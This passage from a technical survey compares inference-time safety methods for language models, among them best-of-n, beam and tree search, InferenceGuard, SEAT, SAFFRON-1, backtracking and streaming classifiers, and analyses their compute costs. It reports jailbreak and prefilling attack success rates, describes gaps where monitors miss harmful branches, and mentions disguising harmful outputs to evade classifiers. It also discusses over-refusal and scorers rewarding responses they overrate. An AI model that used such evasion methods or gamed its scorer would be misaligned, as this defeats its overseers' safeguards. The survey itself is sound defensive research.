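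With a small PaLM 2 model, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise search matched the reward of best-of-n with a K up to ten times smaller than n. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF, measuring reward on whichever objective each method served worst. Blockwise search, choosing among four 16-token blocks at a time, beat best-of-16 over 256-token responses. But the upper bound on KL divergence from the base policy is 10.2 for blockwise search and 1.84 for best-of-16, so some of the gain may come from moving further from that policy.

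### Spending more on the opening

AdaSearch, from Quamar and colleagues, is blockwise best-of-n with more candidates for the early blocks. Its decay schedule multiplies the number of candidates by a constant γ after each block, keeping the total fixed. With four blocks, the same budget as best-of-30 allows 120 block samples. An even split gives each block 30 candidates, while γ = 0.5 gives them 64, 32, 16 and 8. If a jailbreak leaves 2% of the probability on safe openings, the chance of drawing at least one is 45% with 30 candidates and 73% with 64.

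Quamar and colleagues tested eight models on 300 prompts per dataset and used GPT-4.1 to compare each method's responses with ordinary samples. AdaSearch had a higher win rate than best-of-30 for every model, by 1 to 12 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 5 to 14 on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the schedule. For DeepSeek-7B on HarmfulQA, the average reward was 0.23 with the decay schedule, 0.22 with the opposite schedule and 0.20 with an even split.

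The best schedule also depends on the task. Quamar and colleagues point out that code may depend most on its final return statement. Similarly, an attacker could ask for a harmless introduction first, and the harmful part would then come when the search has few samples left.

### Rejecting segments

Blockwise best-of-n accepts its best candidate even when all of them are bad. Segment-level rejection compares each candidate with a threshold instead. In Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, the same lead authors describe a version with segments of fixed length. The program draws one segment, scores the prefix with that segment added, and accepts it with probability

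$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{\beta}\right)\right\}, \qquad \tau_k = \tau_0 + \frac{k}{m}\,(r^* - \tau_0)$$

The method compares each segment's score r with a threshold τₖ, where k is the segment's position among m segments. The starting threshold τ₀ lies between the prompt's own score and r*, the target for the finished response. A segment that reaches its threshold always passes, while one that falls short by β passes 37% of the time and one that falls short by 3β passes 5% of the time. If the method rejects a segment, it draws another.

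The threshold starts low so that the program doesn't spend too long rejecting openings. That seems backwards for safety, since the opening often determines whether the model complies, which is why AdaSearch concentrates its effort there. The published algorithm also has no limit on attempts. Any segment has some chance of passing, so when a prompt has no good continuation, the program eventually accepts a bad one. A safety system would need to cap attempts and return a refusal when it reaches the cap.

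STARS takes its rising threshold from CARDS, which *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) introduced. CARDS ends a segment where the model's uncertainty about the next token is high, so that each scored segment is a more complete unit of meaning. The segments differ in length, which makes it harder to process many prompts in parallel.

The CARDS paper reports better alignment with much less decoding compute than existing methods. In TreeBoN, however, Qiu and colleagues ran CARDS with a Llama 3 8B model and found that it generated about 3,000 tokens per prompt, as many as best-of-16, for responses of at most 192 tokens. They used settings chosen for an older Llama model, which may have caused some of the extra rejections.

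STARS performed about as well as best-of-n with a similar compute budget (n of about 10). These are average win rates over ordinary sampling for six models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for the first two rows:

| Prompts | STARS | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| HarmfulQA | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| HH-RLHF, adversarial prompts | 91.8% | 92.5% |

The paper's text also claims a win over best-of-n for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmfulQA, but its table shows STARS behind, at 71% to 75%.

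### Beams and trees

Blockwise best-of-n and segment rejection keep only one prefix at a time, so a single misleading score can commit the search to a bad opening. Beam search keeps the B best prefixes:

1. Draw several openings from the base policy.
2. Score them and keep the best B.
3. Draw several continuations of each surviving prefix.
4. Score all the extended prefixes together and again keep the best B.
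5. When the responses are complete, return the one with the highest score.

In the bleach example, suppose the scorer rates "Gently" above "Poisonous" because "Gently" sounds harmless. A search that keeps one prefix keeps "Gently", and if it then draws four candidates for the next token, all four are unsafe 41% of the time. If a beam search keeps both openings and draws two candidates for each, all four are unsafe only 0.6% of the time.

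The beam has to contain both openings, though. If the program draws four first tokens and keeps the two with the highest scores, both are "Gently" 92% of the time. Long segments seldom repeat exactly, but prefixes with the same opening can still fill the beam, so removing near-duplicates may help as much as increasing B.

The beam-search version of AdaSearch, AdaBeam, starts with a wide beam and narrows it. On HH-RLHF, Quamar and colleagues report these win rates over ordinary sampling:

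| Model | Best-of-30 | AdaSearch | Beam of constant width | AdaBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 69% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

AdaBeam beat the constant-width beam for all four models at the same compute. Its lead over AdaSearch is harder to interpret because the two may have used different amounts of compute.

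TreeBoN, by Qiu and colleagues, is a beam search designed to generate the same amount of text as best-of-n. By default, it draws 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. It keeps the best 32 and draws four continuations of each, which brings the number of candidates back to 128. After four layers, it uses an ordinary reward model to choose among the 128 finished responses. Speculative rejection also discards weak openings, but TreeBoN uses the freed computation to generate more continuations of the strong ones.

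With a Llama 3 8B model and responses of up to 192 tokens, TreeBoN won at least 60% of comparisons with best-of-128 on each of four datasets, including HH-RLHF. With eight openings and 6.3% of the compute, it won 55%. Each figure comes from three runs on 100 prompts, so the true result behind the 55% could be a tie. GPT-4 judged the responses on overall quality rather than harm. Some of the gain probably comes from the DPO score used to guide pruning, since that score also did well without a tree.

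### Keeping within a safety budget

A beam search that ranks prefixes by reward minus λ times cost has the same weakness as best-of-n with that score, because helpfulness can make up for harm. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat safety as a constraint instead. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a budget d for its total cost and tracks what remains:

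$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Here z is the scaled remaining budget and c is the cost of the newest token. The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less. Ji and colleagues set it to 0.999, so the rule is close to plain subtraction. Suppose the budget is 10 and a prefix has used 8. A continuation that costs 3 is unacceptable, however helpful it is, though it would be acceptable after a harmless prefix. The search therefore includes the remaining budget in the state it uses to choose what comes next.

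"Almost surely safe" means that the probability of a response's cost going over the limit is zero. This is stricter than limiting the average cost. If 99 responses have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100, the average is 1, well within a limit of 10, yet one response is far over it.

The proof assigns an infinite penalty to any response that exhausts its budget. If such responses had any positive probability, the expected penalty would be infinite. A policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore produce them with probability zero.

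The theorem applies to the optimal policy and requires that some policy can stay within budget. InferenceGuard approximates that policy with a finite beam search. It draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens and keeps the best quarter of them. A small critic network uses the model's hidden states to predict whether a prefix will finish within budget and how helpful the response will be. If no candidate looks safe, InferenceGuard draws again and bars the tokens that failed candidates used at the same positions. If none looks safe after two rounds, it continues with the best it has, so it can still go over budget.

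The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the learned cost model, because a dangerous answer counts as safe if the model gives it a low cost. The proof further assumes that costs are never negative, since a negative cost would restore part of the budget. Many of the average costs in the experiments are negative, so an implementation would have to treat negative costs as zero for the theorem to apply.

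Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. "Within budget" is the share of responses whose total cost stayed at or below 10:

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Beaver: within budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 6.2 | 75.9% | 5.8 |
| Best-of-200, weighted cost (λ = 5) | 54.2% | 5.3 | 85.8% | 6.6 |
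| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 7.5 | 97.8% | 9.0 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.3 | 97.4% | 10.3 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.1 | 99.7% | 10.3 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.8 | 100% | 10.3 |

The budget did better than the weighted cost on both safety and reward. On Alpaca, the weighted version had a lower average cost (−0.72 compared with 0.67), but more of its responses went over budget. It gave up helpfulness to make safe responses safer, while the budget method has no incentive to lower the cost of a response already within budget.

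InferenceGuard's advantage over the other budget methods was large for Alpaca and small for Beaver. 9% of Alpaca's responses still went over budget, which shows how far the finite search falls short of the theorem. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the 100% for Beaver means that no response went over budget by that model's scores. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

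### Accumulating risk along each branch

A strict limit can cause over-refusal if the scorer reacts to isolated words. A user who asks how to kill a process in Linux needs an answer that contains the word "kill". Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, address this with SEAT, which smooths the risk over many tokens. It writes four responses (branches) in parallel and measures risk at each step as

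$$U_t = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_t} p_t(v)\,\bigl(1 - s_t(v)\bigr), \qquad R_t = \rho R_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,U_t, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

The set 𝒱ₜ contains the most likely next tokens, which together have about 80% of the probability. The base policy assigns token v a probability p, and a reward model assigns it a safety score s between 0 and 1. U is therefore the probability the model places on unsafe tokens, whether or not it generates them. R is a running average in which each new step has a weight of 20% when ρ = 0.8.

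Suppose R is 0.1 and the system treats values above 0.5 as dangerous. One token with a risk of 0.9 raises R only to 0.26, and R falls again if the next tokens are harmless. If the risk stays at 0.9, R passes 0.5 at the fourth token. A monitor that used only U would refuse at the first high-risk token.

In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the harmless prompts had the higher risk at 37% of steps before smoothing and 10% after. Tan and colleagues also prove that smoothing tightens a bound on attack success, but the bound is uninformative at these settings. Limiting false refusals to 5% over 100 tokens would require a threshold above 1, which R cannot reach.

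SEAT converts each branch's R into an overall safety score. The score gives 80% of the weight to the branch's own risk and 20% to its risk relative to the other branches. The system refuses only if all four branches score below 0.75 at the same step. Otherwise it returns the branch with the highest final score.

Requiring agreement between branches prevents one unlucky branch from causing a refusal, but it makes attacks easier to miss. If the monitor catches a harmful branch 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it catches all four harmful branches only 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, the system returns the highest-scoring branch, which may be one the monitor missed.

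The table compares SEAT with SafeDecoding, which favours the opening words of refusals. The first four columns show attack success rates for different jailbreak methods, and the last two show how often the system refused harmless requests that sound dangerous:

| Model | Method | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | SEAT | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 9% |
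| | SafeDecoding | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | SEAT | 2% | 8% | 6% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| | SafeDecoding | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |

SafeDecoding blocked slightly more attacks on Llama 2, but SEAT refused far fewer harmless requests on both models. However, the attack results may overstate SEAT's safety. Llama Guard 1B judged which attacks succeeded, and SEAT's reward model, which Qiu and colleagues built for SAFFRON-1, is a fine-tuned Llama Guard 1B model. The two probably miss some of the same harmful text, so the search may favour responses that the judge wrongly counts as safe. A different model, Qwen3-30B, gave SEAT's responses average scores between 1 and 1.6 on a scale where 5 is highly unsafe, which is somewhat reassuring.

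SEAT's false-refusal rates are also surprisingly low. A defence that only screens prompts for unusual text, and so should leave ordinary requests alone, had refusal rates of 96% and 100% on OR-Bench. This suggests that the models themselves refuse most of those requests. If so, SEAT would have to turn refusals into answers, which a monitor can't do just by waiting longer before it intervenes. Alternatively, the researchers' keyword matching may have missed some of SEAT's refusals.

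Tan and colleagues removed parts of SEAT to see what each contributed. Removing the comparison between branches raised false refusals on XSTest from 3% to 41%, and removing the smoothing as well raised them to 93%. The second increase is good evidence that smoothing reduces false refusals. The first is harder to interpret because the comparison always raises the safest branch's score, so removing it also makes the refusal rule stricter.

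Anyone implementing SEAT will also have to resolve an inconsistency. In the text, each branch samples its tokens, but the published algorithm always appends the candidate with the highest safety score. Followed literally, the algorithm would produce four identical branches.

### Backtracking

A search that only moves forward can't undo its early choices, and a beam helps only if it still holds a candidate that begins differently. Backtracking lets the program return to an earlier point and choose again, using information from the text that followed.

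How far the program backtracks affects the result. In the bleach example, if it detects every unsafe second token and replaces only that token, this has the same effect as masking, and 70% of responses still begin with "Gently". If it discards the whole response and starts again, the share falls to the exact 34%. A full restart corrects the choice of opening as well as the unsafe token, but it discards good text along with the bad.

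*RAIN* (2023) adds backtracking to an unmodified model. It builds a tree in which each node is a short sequence of tokens, and alternates between a forward search that extends a branch and a backward search that returns to earlier nodes to try another route. The model evaluates its own partial responses, so RAIN needs no separate reward model. However, a jailbreak that affects the model's writing might also affect its evaluations.

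Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead train the model to signal when to start again. The model writes a special reset token followed by a new response, and the system deletes everything up to and including that token from the output. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which can help it avoid the same mistake.

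Training has two stages:

1. The model sees a prompt and the beginning of an unsafe response, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. The training doesn't reward it for producing the unsafe beginning.
2. In preference training, the model learns to prefer resetting over finishing an unsafe response. It also learns to prefer a safe response over one that resets partway through and becomes unsafe.

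The first stage resembles a prefilling attack, in which the model has to abandon an opening that it didn't write.

The researchers used 1,033 harmful prompts to compare these models with versions trained on the same data without resets. Unsafe responses fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B, with little change in general ability. The abstract gives 6.1% as the starting figure for Llama, which doesn't match the results table. Resets also improved safety against four kinds of attack, including one designed to defeat them. Llama Guard 2 selected the safety training data and judged the responses, so its mistakes could have affected both.

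Nearly all of the improvement came from the second stage. Llama used the reset token on 0.2% of the test prompts after the first stage and on 50% after the second. The comparison model gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, so many resets must have discarded openings that would have led to safe answers, unless the training made unsafe openings more common. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

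A reset works well when the model should refuse a request, but it discards good text when a long, useful answer contains one bad sentence. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains the model to name the type of violation and then specify how many tokens to delete, so it can keep the text before the problem and continue from there.

All of these methods can remove text from the final response, so a system that displays each word immediately would show the user a harmful passage before deleting it. To prevent this, the system has to hold back enough text to cover the longest deletion it might make. If the method can restart from the beginning, the system has to hold back the entire response.

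## Budgeting compute and delay

A budget needs separate entries for the tokens the base model processes, the number and size of scorer calls, the memory that unfinished responses occupy, and the time until the first visible token. Delay needs its own entry because holding back text makes the user wait but adds almost no computation, while other parts of a search add a lot of computation without making the user wait.

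### Counting the work for a 500-token response

A common approximation is that a model uses two floating-point operations per parameter to process one token. This leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text, but that computation is fairly small at 500 tokens. By this estimate, a base model with 8 billion parameters uses 0.016 TFLOP per token, and a scorer with 1 billion uses 0.002 TFLOP. Generating an ordinary 500-token response with the base model therefore takes 8 TFLOP, ignoring the prompt.

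Best-of-16 generates 8,000 tokens and calls the scorer once for each of the 16 finished responses. The base model uses 128 TFLOP and the scorer uses 16 TFLOP.

Top-10 token scoring, the approach in ARGS, generates only 500 tokens but scores ten candidates for each, which takes 5,000 scorer calls. If every call starts again from the first token of the response, the scorer processes about 1.25 million tokens. The total compute is 2,513 TFLOP, 17 times that of best-of-16.

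Caching reverses that ranking. If a transformer scorer stores its intermediate results for every token it has processed (the key-value or KV cache), each call processes only the new token. The total then falls to 18 TFLOP, an eighth of what best-of-16 uses.

| Method | Tokens through the base model | Scorer calls | Tokens through the scorer | Total TFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 500 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
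| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 | 8,000 | 144 |
| Top-10, scorer rereads the text | 500 | 5,000 | 1,252,500 | 2,513 |
| Top-10, scorer with a cache | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 18 |
| One call for all next tokens, with a cache | 500 | 500 | 500 | 9 |
| Top-10, probe on the base model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 80 |

Only scorers that read from left to right can use a cache this way, which rules out models like DeBERTa that read in both directions. Some scorers also need a closing instruction after the response, which they have to process again for every candidate. A 20-token instruction would raise the cached total from 18 to 218 TFLOP, more than best-of-16 uses.

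The scorer's size also affects compute, since many reward models are as large as the model they guide. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-16 uses 256 TFLOP, cached top-10 scoring uses 88, and uncached top-10 scoring uses about 20,000.

A vector-valued scorer reads the prefix once and returns a score for every possible next token. FaRMA works this way, and Rashid and colleagues report that it cut the average generation time on a summarization task from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

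A probe itself takes negligible compute, but it uses the base model's activations, so the base model has to process each candidate before the probe can score it. Scoring ten candidates at every step therefore takes ten passes through the base model. The value filter from Einbinder and colleagues avoids most of this by testing one token first. If the filter accepts that token, no extra pass is needed, because the base model would have had to process it anyway. If the filter rejects 5% of first draws and each rejection leads to 39 more passes, the response takes about 24 TFLOP.

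### Memory and waiting time

When a processor generates one response at a time, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. It can therefore generate 16 responses in little more time than one, as long as they fit in memory. Scoring a finished response is also quick, because the scorer can process all the tokens at once. Token-level search can do less in parallel. It can score the ten candidates for one position together, but it must choose among them before starting on the next position.

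Suppose the base model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a scorer pass takes 5, and a typical response is 500 tokens long. Best-of-16 with parallel generation takes about ten seconds plus a moment for scoring, or longer if any of the 16 responses runs long, and the user sees nothing until then. Top-10 scoring takes 12.5 seconds if it scores the ten candidates together and 35 seconds if it scores them one after another, but the first token can appear after 25 or 70 milliseconds. A vector-valued scorer needs only the prefix, so it can run on a second processor while the base model computes its own probabilities, and the response would take ten seconds, the same as without search.

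The KV cache takes up most of the additional memory. Llama 3 8B stores about 0.13 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, so sixteen 500-token responses need about 1 gigabyte in addition to the 16 gigabytes for the weights. For a 10,000-token prompt, sixteen separate copies of the cache would take 21 gigabytes, and computing each copy would require 160 TFLOP, more than the whole best-of-16 search. The program should process the prompt once and reuse its cache for all the candidates.

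### Why tree search did badly in SAFFRON-1

In SAFFRON-1, Qiu and colleagues measured how much compute safety search uses under attack. The base model was the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and the scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. For each harmful request, they prefilled ten tokens of a compliant answer and let the base model write up to 32 more. The scorer did not see the prefilled tokens.

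At about 90 TFLOP per prompt, best-of-n brought the ASR down to around 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for beam search and about 0.8 for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of continuations and uses results from deeper in the tree to choose which branch to extend. These figures come from a tenth of the Harmful HEx-PHI dataset. The rates in a related table are all multiples of 1/32, so the sample was probably 32 prompts, and the gap between best-of-n and beam search could partly be chance. But the three methods rank in the same order on the full dataset.

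Qiu and colleagues blame the scorer calls. Best-of-n makes one call per response, while a tree search makes one for every continuation it considers, so exploring more widely uses up the budget. They call this the exploration–efficiency dilemma and tested it by varying how much each search explored:

| Search | Setting | TFLOP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 continuations per prefix | 122 | 0.781 |
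| | 4 continuations per prefix | 320 | 0.562 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | no lookahead | 81 | 0.906 |
| | 2 steps of lookahead | 87 | 0.875 |

More exploration did make both searches safer. To show that it was inefficient, the paper defines efficiency as

$$\text{ScalEff} = \frac{\log(\text{TFLOP limit} / \text{TFLOP})}{\text{ASR}}$$

and sets the limit at 500 for beam search and 100 for tree search. By this measure the wider beam is less than half as efficient. But the limit is arbitrary, and with one above about 3,800 TFLOP the wider beam would come out ahead. The direct comparison is better evidence for the diagnosis: beam search spent 320 TFLOP to reach an ASR that best-of-n beat with about 90.

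The paper also suggests that tree search works better in mathematics because several solutions can vote on an answer, which open-ended safety questions don't allow. That seems a less convincing explanation for the gap, since best-of-n can't use voting on those questions either.

### One scorer call for every next token

The remedy in SAFFRON-1 is a vector-valued scorer called a multifurcation reward model. If R is an ordinary scorer that returns one number for a prefix, the multifurcation model M takes a prefix s and returns a vector whose entry for each token a satisfies

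$$M(s)_a \approx R(sa)$$

where sa is the prefix with that token added. SAFFRON-1 uses M in a beam search that extends each prefix by one token at a time. It considers only the most probable next tokens that together have about 80% of the probability, and one call to M scores them all. At width 32, meaning 32 prefixes in the beam, a 32-token response takes 1,024 calls. A scorer that returned one number would need 10,240 if each prefix had ten plausible next tokens.

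Training M on the full vector would require a call to R for every plausible token at every position. Qiu and colleagues train only the entry for the token that comes next in the training text, using squared error. They ran Llama Guard over conversations from HH-RLHF to get 4 million scores, then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard on them. Most of the copy's predictions were within 1 point of the original's, on scores that ran from −10 to 10.

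Some tokens, including many from other languages, never occur in the training text, so their entries are unreliable. The search bans these tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity. A developer who wanted safe answers in Thai would need to train on Thai text first.

Prefixes in a beam usually share much of their text, so the program stores the KV cache as a tree and keeps each shared stretch only once. If 64 prefixes of 32 tokens each share their first 24 tokens, the tree holds 536 tokens instead of 2,048. Best-of-n still performed worse in the scaling comparison when it used the same kind of cache.

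For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave every method the average compute of best-of-32. The entries are ASRs:

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-n | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

With 200 prompts in the first dataset and 330 in the second, the gap between SAFFRON-1 and best-of-n is too large to be chance. On the scaling plot, SAFFRON-1 reached an ASR of about 0.4 with 60 TFLOP, while best-of-n needed about 190. A wider beam lowered the ASR on Harmful HEx-PHI further:

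| Width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0.827 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.497 | 0.382 | 0.336 |

Each doubling of the search width lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 12 percentage points. A third of the attacks still succeeded at width 64, so although this search uses less compute than best-of-n, it is far from a sufficient defence against prefilling.

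It is unclear how far the results depend on the judge, which the paper never names. The paper describes it only as a separate model, which could mean separate from the base model or from the scorer. If the judge was also Llama Guard 3 1B, it would share the scorer's mistakes, and the results could overstate safety in the same way as SEAT's.

The 32-token limit is a serious restriction. It allows for one or two sentences, and a model can begin with a disclaimer and still give harmful instructions afterwards. The multifurcation model reduces the compute needed for token-level search but doesn't fix this problem, because it was trained to imitate Llama Guard's verdict on the text so far, not to predict how the response will end.

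Qiu and colleagues tested one small base model and did not measure refusals of harmless requests. The scorer works only with models that share its tokenizer, because each entry in the vector corresponds to a particular token. They point out that the defence is only for models whose weights are private, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the search.

### Dropping weak candidates early

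Speculative rejection reduces the cost of best-of-n without scoring every token. Sun and colleagues noticed that best-of-n leaves most of a processor's memory empty at the start, when the responses are short. Their program fills it:

1. Start as many responses as the processor can hold in its early stages, possibly thousands.
2. Generate until memory is nearly full.
3. Score the unfinished responses and stop the lowest-scoring fraction α.
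4. Continue with the rest, repeating steps 2 and 3 whenever memory fills up again.
5. Return the finished response with the highest score.

Suppose a program starts 64 responses, each up to 500 tokens long, and keeps the better half after 125, 250 and 375 tokens. It generates 15,000 tokens in total, compared with 32,000 for best-of-64. It never holds more than 8,000 tokens in memory, which is what best-of-16 needs at the end. The search uses almost twice the compute of best-of-16, but much of the extra work uses capacity that would have been idle, so the delay should grow by less than the compute does.

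The larger starting pool could help a lot under a jailbreak. If 1% of responses are safe, 16 draws include a safe one 15% of the time and 64 draws include one 47% of the time. The gain disappears if the scorer discards the safe candidates early, and the evidence on early scores is mixed.

Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The largest best-of-n run that fitted on one 80-gigabyte processor was best-of-120. With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, speculative rejection on one processor matched the reward of best-of-n on 16 to 32 processors (1,920 to 3,840 responses) and took a similar amount of time. Some of the advantage may come from engineering, because they wrote an efficient inference system for speculative rejection and used a standard library function for best-of-n.

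The reported saving of 85.5% of the tokens comes from a single prompt with 1,000 responses. It assumes a cutoff set exactly at the eventual winner's early score, which can't be known in advance.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses with those from best-of-120. These win rates correct for the judge's preference for longer answers:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
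| Best-of-1,920 | 76% | 61% | 53% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Speculative rejection (α = 0.5) | 73% | 78% | 59% |

The 78% is surprising because dropping candidates cannot raise the best score in a given pool. The method must have started with a larger pool or found answers that GPT-4 rated more highly than the scorer did. The efficiency gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned model, whose shorter responses leave fewer chances to reject candidates. Refusals are even shorter, so a chat model that refuses most harmful requests would probably gain less still. None of the tests involved attacks.

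### Stopping unsafe output instead of searching

Another option that uses much less compute is to generate one response and stop it if it becomes unsafe. A streaming classifier scores the text as the base model generates it and ends the response when the score crosses a threshold. Because the classifier does not need to compare alternatives, a probe can serve as the classifier without extra passes through the base model.

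Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best-documented example. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and outputs separately. It added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the current design adds roughly 1% to compute when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

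*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against attackers who disguise outputs, for example by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the response. The researchers first built an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute than the old system, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to decide which exchanges to send to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced this added classifier with a linear probe.

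In the two-classifier version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which brings the average down to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

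| System | Compute, relative to the old system | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The reduction in compute is clear, but the refusal and vulnerability rates are harder to interpret. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares different deployments. In this table, the old system's refusal rate is only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The final system's vulnerability rate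 is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, attackers would be expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The probe's training also shows how stopping differs from searching. With ordinary training, a harmless opening that turns harmful half the time gets a 50% risk. That forecast suits a search, but a stopping rule based on it might block the harmless half as well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in the training loss by

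$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where z̄ₜ is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and react only when harmful text appears. A developer who reused this probe as a value function would get a myopic search.

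*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that a linear probe performs about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the base model. TrajGuard, from Liu and colleagues, uses a similar two-step design on open models. It compares hidden states in eight layers with typical harmless and harmful ones, and calls a language model judge only after three high risk scores in a row. It adds 5.2 milliseconds per token, or 2.6 seconds over a 500-token response, with false positives below 1.5%.

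False-positive rates depend heavily on the topic and the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology-related interventions by about 85%, which suggests many of the earlier ones were unnecessary. The 0.05% figure therefore applies to one system and its traffic, and a classifier covering every kind of harm would probably intervene more often.

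Detecting misuse after the model replies can tolerate more false alarms than refusing requests can. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it replies, which takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the KV cache. At a 1% false-positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. That helps reviewers find misuse, but a system that refused 1% of harmless requests would annoy a lot of people.

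For a plainly harmful request, stopping is about as useful to the user as search and takes far less compute, with 1% overhead compared with 1,700% for best-of-16 in the example above. Search is more useful when a legitimate question draws an unsafe answer, because it may find a safe one. When a user asked which drug to use for suicide, SAFFRON-1 declined to name one and pointed to a crisis hotline, whereas a classifier alone would have cut the response off. A fallback model can provide some of this benefit. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and may pass flagged requests to a less capable model, though it blocks some outright.

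A system could also search only after it has stopped an exchange. Running best-of-16 on the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates would roughly double total compute, but running it only on the 0.05% that the full system refuses would add about 0.9%. But those few exchanges are hard to search. If 1% of the responses to a prompt are safe and the scorer wrongly passes 1% of the unsafe ones, about half of the responses that pass are unsafe.

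## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the scorer

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring one selects for both. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

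Suppose a response's true quality and the scorer's error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The highest-scoring of 256 averages 4.0, also split evenly. As the number of responses grows, the selected response's error increases, but so does its quality. A widening gap between score and quality therefore doesn't prove that the search has gone too far. Outputs get worse only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those scoring slightly lower.

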